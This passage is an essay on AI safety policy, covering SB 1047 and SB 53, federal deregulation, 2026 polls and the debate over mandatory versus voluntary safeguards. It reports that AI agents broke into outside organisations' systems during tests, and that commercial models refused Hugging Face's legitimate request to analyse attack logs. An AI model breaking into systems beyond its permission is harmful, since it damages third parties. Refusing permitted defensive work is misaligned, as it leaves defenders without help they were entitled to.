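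Newsom's stated reasons for the veto may not have been his real ones. He began his veto message by noting that 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies are in California, and Nancy Pelosi and other members of Congress had urged him to veto the bill. But this suggests that he was worried about the industry, not that he thought the danger had been imaginary. In September 2025, after another year without the predicted harms, he signed a narrower law, SB 53, which requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. If the absence of those harms was weakening support for safeguards in California, it had not weakened it enough to prevent the law.

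Support for safeguards did fall in the federal government, but there are two other obvious causes. Donald Trump, who wanted fewer rules, replaced Joe Biden as president in January 2025, and his advisers saw AI as a race. Fortune (2026) reports that Sacks equated calls for more safety infrastructure with abandoning the race. The timing also makes the lack of a disaster less likely to be the main cause. Trump revoked Biden's order on AI safety on his first day in office, more than six months before Sacks declared the warnings wrong. A disaster in 2024 might have made the order harder to revoke, so the lack of one may have contributed a little.

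### What changed when AI agents broke into outside systems

In 2026 AI agents built by OpenAI and Anthropic broke into other organisations' systems during tests, in some cases while the companies' protections were reduced or misconfigured. If safeguards had come to look like overreaction because they worked, this visible harm should have revived support for them.

Some of what followed fits. In July, according to Fortune (2026), more than 1,100 people who worked at the leading AI companies called on the US government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI development. OpenAI's chief scientist and co-founders of Anthropic were among those who signed their open letter. In August OpenAI said it had paused part of its training for two weeks, according to the Axios article "OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face". In September it paused training of its latest models altogether,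 according to the Associated Press article "OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites". On 29 September six technology companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House that committed them to internal controls and an outside auditor but cannot be enforced in court.

But concern inside the companies was not new. Jacob Coxon, a researcher, quit Anthropic in September, warning that AI could kill everyone. Fortune counts his departure as at least the fifth notable resignation or mass statement over safety at the leading companies since 2023. This one was different partly because colleagues backed him in public. Evan Hubinger, who leads an alignment team at Anthropic, put the chance of human extinction within a decade above 10% and said the company had no concrete plan for controlling superintelligent systems. The incidents probably made others more willing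 to listen to people who were already worried.

Public opinion is harder to judge because the later polls asked different questions. In mid-September, most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, according to CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026). Very few wanted to stop AI completely, partly because they thought the United States had to compete with China. AP's *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* reports that 64% held that view in a poll before the midterms.

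The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* describes a third poll, in which 73% saw a high risk of AI hacking secure systems, 65% saw a high risk of it eliminating many jobs, and 33% saw a high risk of it causing human extinction. People seem to have given the highest rating to the danger that had just been in the news, as one would expect if visible harm drives concern. Without the same poll from June, though, we can't tell whether the 73% was an increase.

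Support had fallen most in the federal government, and its position changed least after the break-in. Trump called warnings about AI a "hoax" and opposed slowing development because China might gain an advantage. The accord he announced left the companies to police themselves. Columnists also kept calling the alarm hysteria after hearing about the break-in. If the quiet before the break-in had been the main reason for their doubts, the break-in should have changed more minds, so politics and competition look like better explanations.

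*Will there be warning shots?*, a page on the website for Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, doubts that people would make good use of a visible near-disaster. It compares AI developers to alchemists who see their colleagues going mad from an unknown poison but don't understand the problem well enough to stop it. OpenAI's pauses suggest that this is a little too pessimistic, since the company stopped work that it had strong commercial reasons to continue, but the accord fits the pessimistic view better.

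### Law, voluntary rules or fewer safeguards

People can agree that a safeguard worked, as the limits on sexualised images seem to have, and still disagree about what to do next.

Some people want the law to require safeguards. When a precaution works, the company sees its cost every month but not the harm it prevents, so it will be tempted to cut the precaution. Competition adds to the temptation. *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation* (2025) quotes a clause under which OpenAI may adjust its safeguards in response to another developer, provided it first judges that this would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, announces the change, and remains more protective than the other developer. Suppose, on an invented scale, that OpenAI's safeguards rate 9 out of 10 and a careless rival's rate 3. If the rival's release has already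 created most of the danger, OpenAI could argue that dropping to 4 adds little. A law that applied to both companies would remove that excuse.

The dispute over such a law was lively by August 2026. Sacks accused Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, of wanting a "DMV for AI", a reference to the state offices that license American drivers and are notorious for their queues. Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI'*, answers that many industries thrive despite safety regulation. Buccino makes a similar point about expertise, noting that aviation regulators don't need to build aircraft. The best argument against such a law is that it can require the wrong thing for years. If the limit of 10²³ operations had become law in 2023, companies might still be arguing about how to repeal it.

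Others would leave safeguards voluntary, as the White House accord does. Companies introduced the biology classifiers although no law required them, and they can change a filter in days when a better one appears. The weakness of this approach is that outsiders have to trust the companies, as they did with the 2024 election accord. Respondents to the CBS News poll tended to doubt that AI companies would manage the technology responsibly by themselves.

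A few people want to relax some safeguards because they get in the way of defenders. When Hugging Face was investigating the attack on its systems, it first tried the leading commercial models, which blocked its requests because the logs it submitted were full of real attack commands. henryaj's *Maybe it was worse to be right about AI* quotes the company's account and finds it ironic that Chinese models could carry out attacks that American ones refused to help stop. This is a good reason to give verified defenders fuller access, as Anthropic did with its restricted model, but not to give it to everyone.

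The philosophical paper *AI Safety: A Climb To Armageddon?* (2024) makes the more radical argument that safety measures can be dangerous. It assumes that AI will eventually fail badly and that a more powerful system will do more damage when it fails. Safety measures let developers build more powerful systems before the failure, just as a climber with better equipment may fall from higher up. Levees can have a similar effect. But the argument fails if people can prevent the failure altogether, or if they use the extra time to learn how to limit the damage. It also depends on people learning from small accidents, and the response to the incidents of 2026 was mixed.

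### Acting before there is proof

The *International AI Safety Report*, which about 100 experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio published in January 2025, describes an "evidence dilemma" for governments. If they act early, on limited evidence, they may impose measures that prove useless or unnecessary, but if they wait for strong evidence, the danger may arrive too quickly for them to prepare.

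An invented example shows why early action often looks foolish. A safeguard costs $1 billion and would certainly prevent a disaster that has a 5% chance of happening and would cost $100 billion. The safeguard is worth buying because it avoids an average loss of $5 billion. But in 95 cases out of 100, the disaster would not have happened anyway. With the safeguard, no disaster happens in any of the 100 cases, so the five in which it worked look the same as the 95 in which it did nothing. Critics who say the safeguard wasn't needed will usually be right, even though buying it was a sound decision.

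Waiting is riskier when harm arrives suddenly. Moschella thinks the risks of AI will build up gradually, as those of climate change do, which would give governments time to see which ones are serious. The *International AI Safety Report* warns that abilities may appear in sudden jumps. Anthropic's Firefox tests, in which one model far outdid an older one, fit the report's warning. The evidence from biology is closer to Moschella's view so far, since the gains in the laboratory were modest.

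Governments can also require companies to produce the evidence. The report mentions early-warning systems that trigger particular measures when new evidence of danger appears, and rules that would require developers to show that a model is safe before releasing it. Neustadt and Fineberg wanted a similar trigger for swine flu vaccination. Newsom asked for evidence when he vetoed SB 1047, but the companies held much of what he needed. SB 53 will make some of it public, though a company's published safety plan is much weaker evidence than a trial conducted by outsiders.

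### Who gains from claims of averted harm

A company that says its safeguards prevented disasters is also claiming that its product is powerful enough to cause them and that the company can be trusted with it, and both claims are good for business. CMSWire reports that the AI researcher Andrew Ng accused some large technology companies of spreading fear of extinction to avoid competing with open-source AI. Buccino thinks that talk of catastrophe helps companies resist oversight, because if only developers can understand AI, only developers can regulate it. *AI Safety: Necessary, but insufficient and possibly problematic* (2024) objects that companies can call a system safe even when it does the harm its buyers intend, as when police use a racist algorithm to decide where to patrol.

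However, not all of the large companies wanted regulation. NetChoice, which represents several of them, opposed SB 1047, saying the danger was theoretical. People who profit from a claim can also be right, as Y2K consultants were when they made money from a real fault.

The more useful complaint is that AI companies control the evidence. The blogger cablepull points out in *The genAI Safety Cry-Wolf Problem* that these companies issue the warnings and also decide which tests the public sees and when. Their claims of success have a similar problem, because a company that counts its own blocked requests can choose what to count. The biology trial was more informative because an outside organisation, Active Site, ran it and published a result that no count of blocked questions could have shown.
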